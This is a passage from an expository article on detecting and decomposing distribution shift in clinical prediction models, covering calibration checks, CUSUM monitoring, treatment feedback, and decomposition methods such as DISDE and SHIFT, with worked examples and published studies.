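If fever is the only input, the two years look the same until the outcomes arrive. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, MMD, a domain classifier and the model's scores would all give the same results whether 200 patients had sepsis again this year or any other number from 0 to 1,000. Adding inputs does not solve the problem, because the sepsis rate can still change among patients who are alike on all of them.

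Vaccination could cause a change of this kind. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a COVID-19 mortality model trained before vaccines existed would dangerously overestimate the risk afterwards. If the images of vaccinated patients looked like those of earlier patients, an input monitor would not detect the change. Many conditional shifts do come with a visible change in the patients, their tests or their treatment, so an alarm is a good reason to collect outcomes quickly. Because some shifts cause no visible change, the absence of an alarm is a much weaker reason not to collect outcomes.

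When the change is large, collecting enough confirmed outcomes to detect it may not take long. If the risk of sepsis among patients with a fever fell from 20% last year to 5% this year, a doctor who reviewed the charts of 100 such patients would expect to find about 5 cases instead of 20.

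## Detecting change once outcomes are known

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can test for conditional shift directly by comparing its patients' outcomes with the model's predictions. The simplest comparison is the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E). The expected number of deaths is the sum of the predicted risks, so if 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 5%, the expected number is 50. If 70 die, O/E is 70/50, or 1.4.

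This ratio also varies by chance. The standard deviation of the number of deaths is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over all patients, where p is each patient's predicted risk. Here it is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9, so 70 deaths are 2.9 standard deviations above the expected 50. If the model were right, 70 or more deaths would occur in about three such groups in a thousand. With 100 patients, 5 expected deaths and 7 observed, O/E is again 1.4, but the standard deviation is 2.2. Seven or more deaths would then occur in nearly one such group in four. The 95% confidence interval for O/E runs from about 1.1 to 1.75 in the larger group and from 0.6 to 2.8 in the smaller one.

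Detecting smaller changes in risk takes far more patients. If the true risk has risen from 5% to 7%, a hospital with 1,000 patients has about an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. If the risk has risen only to 5.5%, the hospital would need about 15,000 patients for the same chance.

### What the intercept and slope add

O/E gives only the average error. To find out whether the error differs between low and high predictions, an analyst fits a line on the log-odds scale:

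log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (log-odds of the predicted risk)

Here b is the calibration slope, ideally 1. The calibration intercept (called calibration-in-the-large in the 4C studies) is the value of a estimated with b fixed at 1, ideally 0. Some papers, such as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, estimate a and b together. Unless the slope is 1, a then describes the error at a predicted risk of 50% instead of the average error, so intercepts from different papers may not be comparable.

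| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| O/E above 1, intercept above 0, slope near 1 | Similar rise in everyone's odds: a more common or deadlier disease, or a broader outcome definition |
| O/E below 1, intercept below 0, slope near 1 | Similar fall in everyone's odds: better care for all, or a narrower definition |
| O/E below 1, slope below 1 | Risk has fallen most for high-risk patients, perhaps because they receive a new treatment |
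| O/E near 1, slope below 1 | Predictions too extreme: an overfitted model, or inputs that have become less informative |
| O/E near 1, slope above 1 | Predictions too moderate: the inputs now separate patients more sharply |

These are clues to the cause. For example, an overfitted model has a low calibration slope from its first day in a new hospital, so a low slope indicates a change only if it used to be higher.

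*Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* illustrates the first row. The score predicts whether the heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. In Taiwan its intercept was 0.71, so the true odds were about twice the predicted ones, and a predicted chance of 20% corresponded to an actual chance of about 34%. The slope was 0.90, with a confidence interval that included 1. The logistic EuroSCORE, a risk model for heart surgery, showed the opposite error. According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, it quickly became outdated because patients' outcomes were improving so fast.

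The outcome rate alone can mislead about whether a model predicts too much or too little disease. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for obstructed coronary arteries, developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck the model predicted too much disease, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, although the higher disease rate there, 44%, would suggest the opposite. This happened because the Innsbruck patients' inputs produced an average predicted risk even higher than 44%.

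Such errors often don't show up in the AUROC or C-index. In a simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the event rate drifted and the calibration intercept of a model that was not updated moved steadily away from zero. Its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, and its C-index was about the same as that of updated models. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found a similar problem at two German hospitals, where AUROCs stayed steady but calibration changed.

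An intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 can still hide errors that cancel out, such as predicted risks that are too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends. A calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk, would show these errors. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for such a curve. At a death rate of 5%, 4,000 patients are needed to observe 200 deaths.

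### Comparing patients with similar inputs

An O/E of 1.4 can occur without a conditional shift. The earlier model that gave everyone aged 65 and over a risk of 10% would also have this ratio if its patients were older, even with the same risk at each age. The table below uses the same invented risks to show two cases in which 126 of 900 patients die this year. In one case the patients are older, and in the other each age band's risk has risen by 40%.

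| | Last year | This year, if patients are older | This year, if risks have risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths / patients aged 65–79 | 36 / 600 | 18 / 300 | 50 / 600 |
| Deaths / patients aged 80 and over | 54 / 300 | 108 / 600 | 76 / 300 |
| O/E, all patients | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| O/E, aged 65–79 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| O/E, aged 80 and over | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The age bands separate the two explanations, but only because the table includes last year. The O/E of 1.8 among the oldest patients does not show that their risk has changed, because the model underestimated it by just as much last year. Evidence of conditional shift comes from a change in O/E within a group of similar patients. Grouping patients by predicted risk would not have separated the explanations here, because the model gave all of them a risk of 10%.

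With dozens of inputs, a hospital can't form a group for every combination. If it divides patients into 20 groups and expects 50 deaths in total, each group has only 2.5 expected deaths on average, and running 20 tests can produce false alarms, just as testing every input separately can. Broad groups can still contain covariate shift. For example, the group aged 80 and over may now include more 90-year-olds. A sensible compromise is to choose a few groups in advance, using inputs whose distribution has changed and that the model may handle badly. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to validation studies, recommends reporting calibration with confidence intervals for key subgroups as well as for all patients. In practice, hospitals often maintain models using only overall figures. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which followed models of surgical risk through ten years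 of records, monitored and updated them for the whole population at once to reflect this practice.

### Adding up the evidence patient by patient

If a hospital monitors a model by testing each month's patients separately at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing changes. A stricter level reduces that risk, but each test still uses only that month's data, so a small excess of deaths every month might never reach significance.

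The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of evidence of change. In a simple version, each patient adds the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted risk. At a predicted risk of 5%, a patient who dies adds 0.95 and one who survives subtracts 0.05. If the predictions are right, these amounts average zero. If the true risk doubles to 10% while the model still predicts 5%, the total rises by an average of 0.05 per patient.

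A long run of good outcomes could push the total far below zero and delay detection of a later problem, so the software resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. This is equivalent to calculating the excess of deaths since every possible starting date and keeping the largest, which makes sense because nobody knows when a change began. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a control limit. A second chart with the signs reversed detects falling risk.

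The table gives approximate averages for this chart, calculated for patients with a predicted risk of 5%. The delays are calculated as if the total were at zero when the risk changes.

| | Limit of 10 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients until a false alarm, if nothing changes | 2,300 | 8,700 |
| Patients until an alarm, if risk doubles to 10% | 190 | 390 |
| Patients until an alarm, if risk rises to 6% | 760 | 1,750 |

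Doubling the limit cuts false alarms to about a quarter but roughly doubles the time to detect a real change. At 500 patients a month, the lower limit would produce a false alarm about every four and a half months and detect a doubling of risk in under two weeks. The higher limit would produce a false alarm about every 18 months and take more than three weeks to detect the same change. The better choice depends on how much work a false alarm causes and how much harm the model could do during the longer delay.

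Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, set the limit by simulation. Their software keeps the real sequence of predictions and generates many artificial sets of outcomes at the rates expected if nothing has changed. It then chooses limits that only a given share of these simulations, such as 10%, will cross during the whole monitoring period. This controls the chance of a false alarm over repeated checks of one model, but not across all the models a hospital monitors. If ten independent charts each have a 10% false-alarm probability, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65%.

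Their chart can also multiply the difference between each patient's outcome and prediction by other variables, so it responds to a change in slope or in one group of patients. It estimates the usual relationship between predictions and outcomes from an initial set of patients, so a model whose error is stable need not set it off. In simulations, the chart gave too many false alarms when this initial set was small. A chart that uses only the predictions cannot distinguish a conditional shift from the ageing population in the earlier table, since both change the outcome rate at a given prediction.

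A moving window is simpler but involves a similar compromise. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes COVID-19 models updated using the most recent 2,000 patients. A smaller window would have reflected changes faster but contained too few patients for some kinds of update, while a larger one might have lagged behind the pandemic.

### When the recorded outcomes mislead

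These methods assume that the hospital knows each patient's outcome. With the Philadelphia cancer model, a hospital may learn of a death within a week but has to wait 180 days to count anyone as a survivor. If staff add outcomes to the chart as they arrive, all the recent patients on it will have died, and O/E will appear to rise sharply. They need to wait until each patient's 180 days are over, which adds six months to every delay in the table. Tracking deaths within 30 days would give an earlier warning, but the hospital would also need 30-day predictions and could miss a change in later deaths. *Validation is not enough* recommends regular checks of the intercept or slope even when outcomes are delayed or partial, provided that the hospital designs the checks deliberately.

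Waiting is less effective at solving the problem of selective testing. Suppose software reports chest X-rays as normal and no radiologist looks at them. A tumour that the software misses may not enter the records for years, so its recorded error rate will be low even if its true rate is high. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of these images. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the software misses an abnormality in fewer than 1% of the images it calls normal. The selection has to be random because the software is more likely to have missed disease in patients who later return with symptoms.

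A new definition of the outcome can look like a sudden change in patients' risk, as with the Medicare sepsis codes. To tell the two apart, staff can apply both the old and new definitions to the same patients for a few months. If O/E is unchanged under the old definition, the new definition probably caused the apparent change in risk.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40 of 100 patients will go into septic shock under usual care. Its alerts lead doctors to give antibiotics sooner, so only 20 go into shock. O/E is 0.5, so the model appears to predict twice as many cases as it should. If the hospital then recalibrates the model to 20%, these patients may fall below the alert threshold. Doctors might stop treating them early, and 40 would again go into shock.

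Feng and colleagues (2022) call this problem confounding medical interventions. Their example is TREWS, a sepsis warning system that earlier research had credited with reducing deaths. Its alerts led doctors to order antibiotics more often and sooner. A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, note that emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient whom a model has labelled as likely to return.

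One remedy is to monitor only patients who received usual care, because the extra treatment could not have changed their outcomes. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, so the model's AUROC or overall error rate among them does not represent its performance across all patients. Calibration at a given predicted risk, which compares that risk with the observed outcome rate, can still be informative. Feng and colleagues (2022) identify two assumptions, either of which makes this comparison valid.

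Conditional exchangeability assumes that treated and untreated patients with the same prediction and the same other recorded characteristics would have had the same risk under usual care. Suppose doctors treat 70 of the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40%. If the assumption holds, about 12 of the 30 untreated patients (40%) will go into shock. But doctors also notice signs that are not in the records. If they leave the healthiest-looking patients untreated, perhaps only 6 of the 30 will go into shock, and a correct model will seem to overestimate risk.

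The alternative assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows for this. It requires only that the difference in risk between untreated patients and everyone with the same prediction stays the same, here 20 percentage points. If 9 of 30 untreated patients go into shock next year, their risk has risen from 20% to 30%, and the risk for everyone with this prediction would have risen from 40% to 50% under usual care. The assumption fails if doctors change whom they treat. If they lose confidence in the alerts and leave sicker patients untreated, the risk among untreated patients will rise even if the disease has not changed.

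In one simulation, Feng and colleagues (2022) changed treatment habits in a way that hid the model's deterioration. When the treatment change and the deterioration began at the same time, the chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%. They consider this coincidence unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model began to fail. But a pandemic can change both the patients and their treatment in the same week, before anyone notices a problem with the model.

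Neither assumption gives information about patients whom doctors always treat. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Alarms came much later when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, because hardly any of them were left to monitor.

Feng and colleagues (2022) also tried their chart on old records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation, and the researchers monitored patients who had received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in December 2019, with a 20% probability of a false alarm over the whole period. The chart began to rise in May 2020 and raised the alarm about half a year later. Possible causes include changes in the use of anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients and the effects of the virus, but the chart could not separate them.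 It also relied on conditional exchangeability given the prediction alone. An anaesthetist who gave an extra drug because a patient had been sick after an earlier operation might have violated this assumption.

A version of the model that they retrained after every ten patients set off no alarm. This is weak evidence that retraining solved the problem, because they began monitoring that version only in October 2020. They had used the earlier patients, including those from the months when the shift seems to have started, to estimate the chart's baseline. Their simulations show more clearly that retraining can delay or prevent an alarm, sometimes because the model recovers before enough evidence accumulates to trigger one.

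### Weighting and randomising treatment

The 2023 paper compares ways to monitor a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, where doctors decide whether to book an early follow-up appointment. One method gives more weight to patients for whom the doctor's decision was unlikely, much as Ulichney and Coston's method does for patients whom doctors seldom test. This corrects the positive and negative predictive values if doctors' decisions depend only on recorded information and every kind of patient has some chance of getting an early appointment and some chance of not getting one. The hospital also needs a preliminary period to learn how doctors respond to the predictions. The more accurate the model, the more likely it is that some patients will almost always or almost never get an early appointment.

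Randomising patients between the two options removes the need to guess why doctors chose one of them. Feng and colleagues (2022) also mention withholding the model's recommendations from a random group where this is ethical. Withholding them would be hard to justify for an alert already known to save lives.

Another method avoids these weights. It checks, separately for each treatment, whether the predicted risks are too extreme in any of several groups. It still requires that doctors base their treatment choices only on recorded information, unless the hospital randomises treatment. In simulations with a sudden change after 500 patients, it was consistently the most sensitive of the methods that accounted for treatment. Monitoring that ignored treatment raised the fastest alarms when risk rose for everyone, partly because the alerts had already lowered the positive predictive value, but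 it was among the slowest methods in some other cases. Randomisation sped up detection only when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without one, because fewer of them remained in the data.

Feng and colleagues (2023) consider the check for extreme predictions a reasonable choice for this model. The check is more sensitive partly because it applies a stricter standard, under which one badly calibrated group is enough to trigger an alarm. They acknowledge that an alarm could mean the model was never well calibrated in that group, so a hospital would need to test for this before monitoring begins.

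### What hospitals have reported

Monitoring of any kind is far from universal. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI systems after introducing them in 2024, most of them without checking continuously for drift. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after release. They call current monitoring manual and sporadic, and want tests with stated error rates that need few confirmed outcomes. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a few recent reports describe monitoring in routine use.

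Some hospitals have begun to organise monitoring across many AI systems. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe Stanford Health Care's monitoring plans, which each specify what to measure, when to review it, who is responsible and what action to take. The plans cover technical failures and benefit to patients as well as accuracy. Few hospital-wide monitoring tools existed, so Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, studied what staff at Vanderbilt would need from one.

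A pilot at the University Hospital of Bern shows how monitoring can help without a calibration test. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes three months of records from an intensive care model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, so the researchers examined the alerts from 212 admissions to measure the problem. The hospital then stopped sending doctors alerts from the first hour after admission.

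A team that plans to monitor outcomes can easily end up not doing so. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes the Mayo Clinic's two years of monitoring a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. Checking for conditional shift would have required a separate supply of data on who received that care. The team intended to build one, but other work took priority, so staff checked the inputs and scores twice a week instead.

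Nearly all of the 14 errors in the sample published by Faust and colleagues were technical, such as server restarts and slow databases. The clearest data shift was a gradual fall in recorded troponin tests, which the team traced to a new laboratory code and corrected. The average predicted probability also rose by 0.005% a day, which they consider a small trend. If they mean percentage points, the increase over two years would be about 3.7 points, a large change for a model whose predictions cluster near zero. Without outcome data, the team could not check whether patients' need for palliative care had risen as well.

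## Dividing a performance drop between inputs and outcomes

A hospital that has outcomes from before and after a change can estimate how much of a rise in error comes from a different mix of patients and how much from different outcomes among similar patients. The basic method first changes the mix of patients while keeping the old error rate for each set of inputs, then switches to the new error rates. A fixed model always makes the same prediction for the same inputs, so its error rate for those inputs can change only if P(Y|X) changes.

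With p(x) and q(x) again as the densities of source and target patients at inputs x, the formula is

increase in error = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] × old error at x + Σ q(x) × [new error at x − old error at x]

The first sum is the part due to inputs, and the second is the part due to the conditional. "Error" can be any loss calculated for each patient separately and then averaged. The AUROC doesn't qualify because it is calculated from pairs of patients.

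In an invented example, the share of patients with a fever rises from 20% in one year to 50% in another. The model's error rate stays at 5% for patients without a fever but rises from 20% to 35% for patients with one.

| | Share with fever | Error without fever | Error with fever | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Only the inputs change | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
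| Only the conditional changes | 20% | 5% | 35% | 11% |
| This year | 50% | 5% | 35% | 20% |

Total error rises by 12 percentage points, from 8% to 20%. Changing the inputs first raises error to 12.5%, and then changing the conditional raises it to 20%, so the inputs get 4.5 points and the conditional gets 7.5. Changing the conditional first raises error to 11%, and then changing the inputs raises it to 20%, so the conditional gets 3 points and the inputs get 9. Depending on the order, an analyst could therefore attribute most of the increase to the outcomes or to the inputs, with correct arithmetic in both cases.

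The two answers differ because each change increases the effect of the other. The new patient mix alone would have added 4.5 points to the overall error rate, and the higher error rate among febrile patients alone would have added 3. The remaining 4.5 points arise because the extra febrile patients, who made up 30% of the total, were also subject to an error rate that had risen by 15 points. These points are attributed to whichever change is applied second in the calculation.

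### A population that both years share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method called DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. It compares old and new outcomes in an artificial population made up of the kinds of patients found in both groups. The density of this shared population is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

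The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the densities must be rescaled to add up to 1. The densities are high only where p(x) and q(x) are both high, and zero where either is zero. In the example, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.143 for patients with a fever and 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.308 for the others. After rescaling, 32% of the shared population has a fever.

DISDE then goes from last year to this year in three steps.

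| Population | Share with fever | Error rates used | Total error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | Old | 8.00% | |
| Shared | 32% | Old | 9.76% | 1.8 points (inputs) |
| Shared | 32% | New | 14.51% | 4.8 points (conditional) |
| Target | 50% | New | 20.00% | 5.5 points (inputs) |

The three methods attribute 3, 4.8 and 7.5 points of the performance drop to the change in the conditional. Each figure is the 15-point rise in error among febrile patients multiplied by their share of the comparison population, which is 20%, 32% and 50% respectively. DISDE's figure of 4.8 lies between the other two and depends on how the shared population is defined. For example, taking the smaller of p(x) and q(x) at each x would give 4.3 points. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice.

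With many inputs, the weights come from a domain classifier, which estimates the probability that a patient came from this year. If the hospital has equal numbers of patients from the two years, 71% of those with a fever and 38% of the others come from this year, and a perfect classifier would output these probabilities. DISDE weights each patient by the probability that they came from the other year. After weighting, 32% of each group has a fever, and the groups' average errors are the 9.76% and 14.51% in the table. If the two years have different numbers of patients, the calculation first corrects for the imbalance.

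Unlike ordinary importance weights, DISDE's weights cannot exceed 1 before rescaling. They can still be close to zero for nearly every patient if the two groups hardly overlap, and the comparison then depends on the few patients who could belong to either group.

### What to do about each term

When the first term is large, the target has more of the kinds of patients who were already hard to predict in the source. Cai and colleagues suggest refitting the model on old records, weighted to resemble the target. When the second term is large, similar patients now have different outcomes, and the remedy is to collect new outcomes or add a missing input that would explain the difference. When the third term is large, the model does badly on patients who were rare or absent in the source, and the remedy is to collect outcomes for more of them.

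They tried these remedies on American census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. In one experiment, they left education out of the inputs, trained the model in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and DISDE attributed much of the gap to the conditional. Adding education to the inputs and refitting on West Virginia's data alone raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

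Two other experiments changed the ages of the people in the training data. In the first, a model trained only on people up to 25 was 66% accurate in the general population. DISDE attributed most of the loss to cases that were rare or absent in training, and training on additional people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In the second, the training data included older people but had too many young ones. DISDE then attributed more of the loss to a higher share of harder cases that were already represented in training, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

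These experiments show that the method can recover a known cause. The researchers created each shift themselves, so they also knew which remedy to try. A hospital that found a large second term would have to work out which input was missing.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested the remedy for the second term on a larger scale. They used a language model to turn each person's census record into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on these lists to predict outcomes such as public health insurance. They then adjusted the network for another state using 32 residents with known outcomes. On the insurance task, this adjustment improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points across 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs. The gain was larger where DISDE had measured a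 larger conditional shift, as one would expect if that term identifies where new outcomes are most useful.

A large first term is a less reliable guide to how to fix the drop. Reweighting helps if the model is too simple, as in the earlier age example, but not if its predicted risks are already correct and the new patients' outcomes are harder to predict.

The first and third terms also should not simply be added to get the total effect of the inputs, because the first uses the old error rates and the third uses the new ones. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction can be somewhat arbitrary. In the fever example, raising the share of febrile patients from 32% to 50% adds 5.5 points at this year's error rates but would have added only 2.7 at last year's. About half of that input term therefore exists only because the relationship between inputs and outcomes also changed.

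### Dividing the inputs with a causal graph

DISDE can show that the mix of patients matters, but not whether the reason is their age, their blood pressure or something else. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the change more finely using a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. If age affects vital signs and both affect survival, the joint distribution splits into three parts: the distribution of age, the distribution of vital signs at each age, and the risk of death given both. The first two parts belong to P(X), so a change in the distribution of vital signs at a given age counts as part of the covariate shift, even though that distribution is conditional on age.

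Their method solves the order problem by averaging over all possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value, after a rule in game theory for sharing a group's gains among its members. In the fever example, it assigns (4.5 + 9)/2 = 6.75 points to the inputs and (7.5 + 3)/2 = 5.25 to the conditional. The parts always add up to the total change, and a part that hasn't changed gets zero. But averaging splits the 4.5 shared points equally by rule, so the split is not evidence of how much of them each change caused.

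The same fall in performance can have a different explanation if the arrows in the graph run the other way. In another invented example, a disease causes fever in 80% of the people who have it, and 10% of other patients have a fever. A simple model diagnoses the disease in everyone with a fever. When 10% of patients have the disease, the model misses it in 2% of all patients and wrongly diagnoses it in 9%, an error rate of 11%. When 30% have it, the model misses it in 6% and wrongly diagnoses it in 7%, an error rate of 13%.

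Only the prevalence has changed, so this is a pure label shift. A graph with an arrow from disease to fever assigns the entire 2-point increase to prevalence. The two-step formula, starting with the inputs, adds 7.1 points for the inputs and subtracts 5.1 for the conditional, because more patients have a fever and a fever is now better evidence of the disease. Both changes are real, but someone who read the two figures as separate problems would look for two causes when there was only one. DISDE can avoid this by using Y instead of X to define the shared population, but the analyst still has to know that label shift is the better description.

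Zhang and colleagues point out that observational data alone are generally not enough to learn the direction of the arrows in the graph. Their method therefore requires a known graph and assumes that the data include every variable in it. If the graph is wrong, the parts still add up to the total performance drop, but the method may attribute a single change to several of them.

The researchers tried the method on intensive care records from eICU, using a model trained at four Midwestern hospitals to predict death and tested on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so higher is worse. The score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients to the training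 data, the score in the South improved by 10.8% and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. Retraining on the Southern patients alone, or on both regions together, worked less well because there were so few Southern patients.

Earlier studies had found little loss of performance between these regions, so the researchers first removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a larger shift. The remedy was to add back the kind of patient they had removed. The experiment is a useful check that the method identifies age when age is partly responsible for the drop, but it gives little evidence of how much age matters when a real model moves between hospitals.

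### Finding the patients behind the fall

An average can also hide which patients are affected. In the fever example, the conditional shift accounts for 7.5 points with the inputs-first formula, but it raises the error rate by 15 points for patients with a fever and doesn't change it for anyone else. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that looks for such groups and doesn't need a detailed causal graph.

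The user of SHIFT first sets the smallest group worth finding, such as 5% of patients, and the smallest fall in performance worth acting on, such as 5 percentage points. The software then splits the data in two. It uses one part to estimate the model's error at each set of inputs in the source and the target, and from the difference it proposes the group in which conditional shift appears to have reduced performance most. It uses the other part to test whether the fall in performance due to conditional shift in that group exceeds the user's threshold. The test needs separate data because a group chosen for its bad results will look bad partly by chance. The software runs a similar search for a group harmed by covariate shift.

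If either test finds such a group, the second stage looks for variables that explain the performance drop. For covariate shift, the software gives one variable its new distribution, keeps the old distribution of the other variables at each value of that variable, and compares the resulting loss with the actual loss. For conditional shift, it models the new risk as depending only on a patient's old risk and the chosen variable. SHIFT flags a variable as a possible explanation if the test cannot rule it out. With few patients, the test can rule out few variables, so a long list of flagged variables may only mean that the sample was too small.

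In one simulation, the outcome shifted only in a group that made up 7.8% of the data, and overall accuracy fell by half a percentage point. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of runs, compared with 26% and 6% for two tests for any change in distribution.

The hospital experiment used a model that predicts unplanned readmission from 27 inputs. Singh and colleagues trained it at an academic hospital (7,468 records) and moved it to a safety-net hospital (6,515 records). Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall. The test for covariate shift identified a group, 41.8% of the safety-net records, in which accuracy fell by 15.4 points. The test for conditional shift was also significant.

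The leading explanation for both shifts was the number of earlier emergency department visits. When one variable seems to explain both kinds of shift, its definition may have changed, so the researchers checked how the two hospitals had extracted it and found a difference. After they corrected this, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant. A hospital that had retrained the model without this check might never have noticed the error.

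The paper's appendix offers another explanation for why performance fell among patients with many emergency visits: people use the emergency department for different reasons at a safety-net hospital. Both explanations could be true. Correcting the extraction would solve only the first problem, because the same number of visits would still mean something different at the two hospitals. A flagged variable is therefore only a starting point for investigation.

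The other main test on real data used 34 census variables to predict who has public health insurance. A neural network trained on Nebraska data lost 13.7 points of accuracy overall when applied to Louisiana, and 19.4 points in a group that made up about half of Louisiana's records. Demographic variables could explain the loss from both kinds of shift. Singh and colleagues then compared a general update with one that used the demographic variables to change predictions only for the affected group.

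| Model | AUROC in Louisiana | AUROC where the general update did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.692 | |
| General update | 0.730 | 0.418 |
| Targeted update | 0.748 | 0.664 |

The targeted update did better, but its overall advantage is small and the confidence intervals overlap (0.728 to 0.768, against 0.710 to 0.750). The researchers chose the group in the last column because the general update performed poorly in it, so that column exaggerates the difference. The AUROCs for that group are also imprecise, with intervals of 0.25 to 0.59 and 0.47 to 0.84. The result supports the modest conclusion that retraining for everyone can harm some people whom the original model served adequately.

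### Which shift is more common

If one kind of shift usually caused most of the performance loss, hospitals could plan for it before they had enough data for a decomposition. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied DISDE to 169 pairs of populations in which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. Conditional shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs, although the paper's introduction puts this share at 80%. An expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised in 2025), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds conditional shift most prevalent.

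The 2023 results come from American census records, traffic accidents and taxi rides. The tasks included predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000, whether an accident is severe and whether a taxi ride lasts at least half an hour. None of the data were clinical, and Liu and colleagues say medicine might show different types of shift. The pairs also come from only seven settings. Most of these settings compare one source with many targets, so an unusual source could affect dozens of pairs.

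Nearly all the comparisons were between places. The main comparison over time used a model of public insurance in New York, trained on 2010 data and applied in 2017. Its performance fell by 6.4 points, and DISDE attributed only 13% of that drop to conditional shift. One example can't establish that inputs matter more over time, but it is a reason not to apply the 87% figure to a model used for years in the hospital where it was trained.

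Liu and colleagues suspect that conditional shifts are common in tabular data because tables omit relevant variables, whereas an image contains most of what someone needs to label it. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this view. They trained models to detect tumour tissue using microscope images from each of five hospitals, then applied them to images from the other four. Covariate shift accounted for most of the fall in accuracy. Pathologists had labelled the images by looking at them, so the same image was less likely to have a different label at another hospital.

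Hospital records are tables that omit a great deal, so the same reasoning would predict many conditional shifts, but the clinical evidence is mixed. In the readmission study, each kind of shift harmed at least one group of patients. The 4C results described earlier point mainly to changed inputs in Britain's second COVID-19 wave and mainly to conditional shift in Italy in 2022. These cases show that either kind can dominate in medicine, but they are far too few to tell which does so more often. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* describes 15 prediction tasks, including some in health care, that researchers could use to repeat the analysis on clinical tables.

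### New diseases, missing inputs and small samples

The two-step formula can't divide a performance drop caused by a new disease, because it requires the model's earlier error rate for patients with that disease, and there were no such patients. Suppose a model has an error rate of 8% before the pandemic. During the pandemic, 20% of patients have COVID-19, which a perfect test identifies, and the model is wrong for 38% of them. Its error rate for everyone else is still 8%, so the overall rate rises 6 points to 14%. DISDE can still produce an answer because its shared population excludes the COVID-19 patients. Its first two terms are zero, and the third, which counts as a change in inputs, accounts for all 6 points.

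Removing the test result from the inputs turns this into a conditional shift, as in the earlier example of fever and COVID-19. If patients with COVID-19 look the same as everyone else on the remaining inputs, DISDE assigns all 6 points to the conditional. A statement that "most of the fall came from the inputs" is therefore incomplete unless it lists the inputs.

The choice of inputs had a large effect in real data too. When Liu and colleagues moved an income model from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by about 10 points, mostly because of conditional shift. They suspected that language was involved, and adding each person's English proficiency to the inputs reduced the loss to about 2 points. The same input brought no significant improvement when the model moved to South Dakota, so a variable that explains one shift may not help with another.

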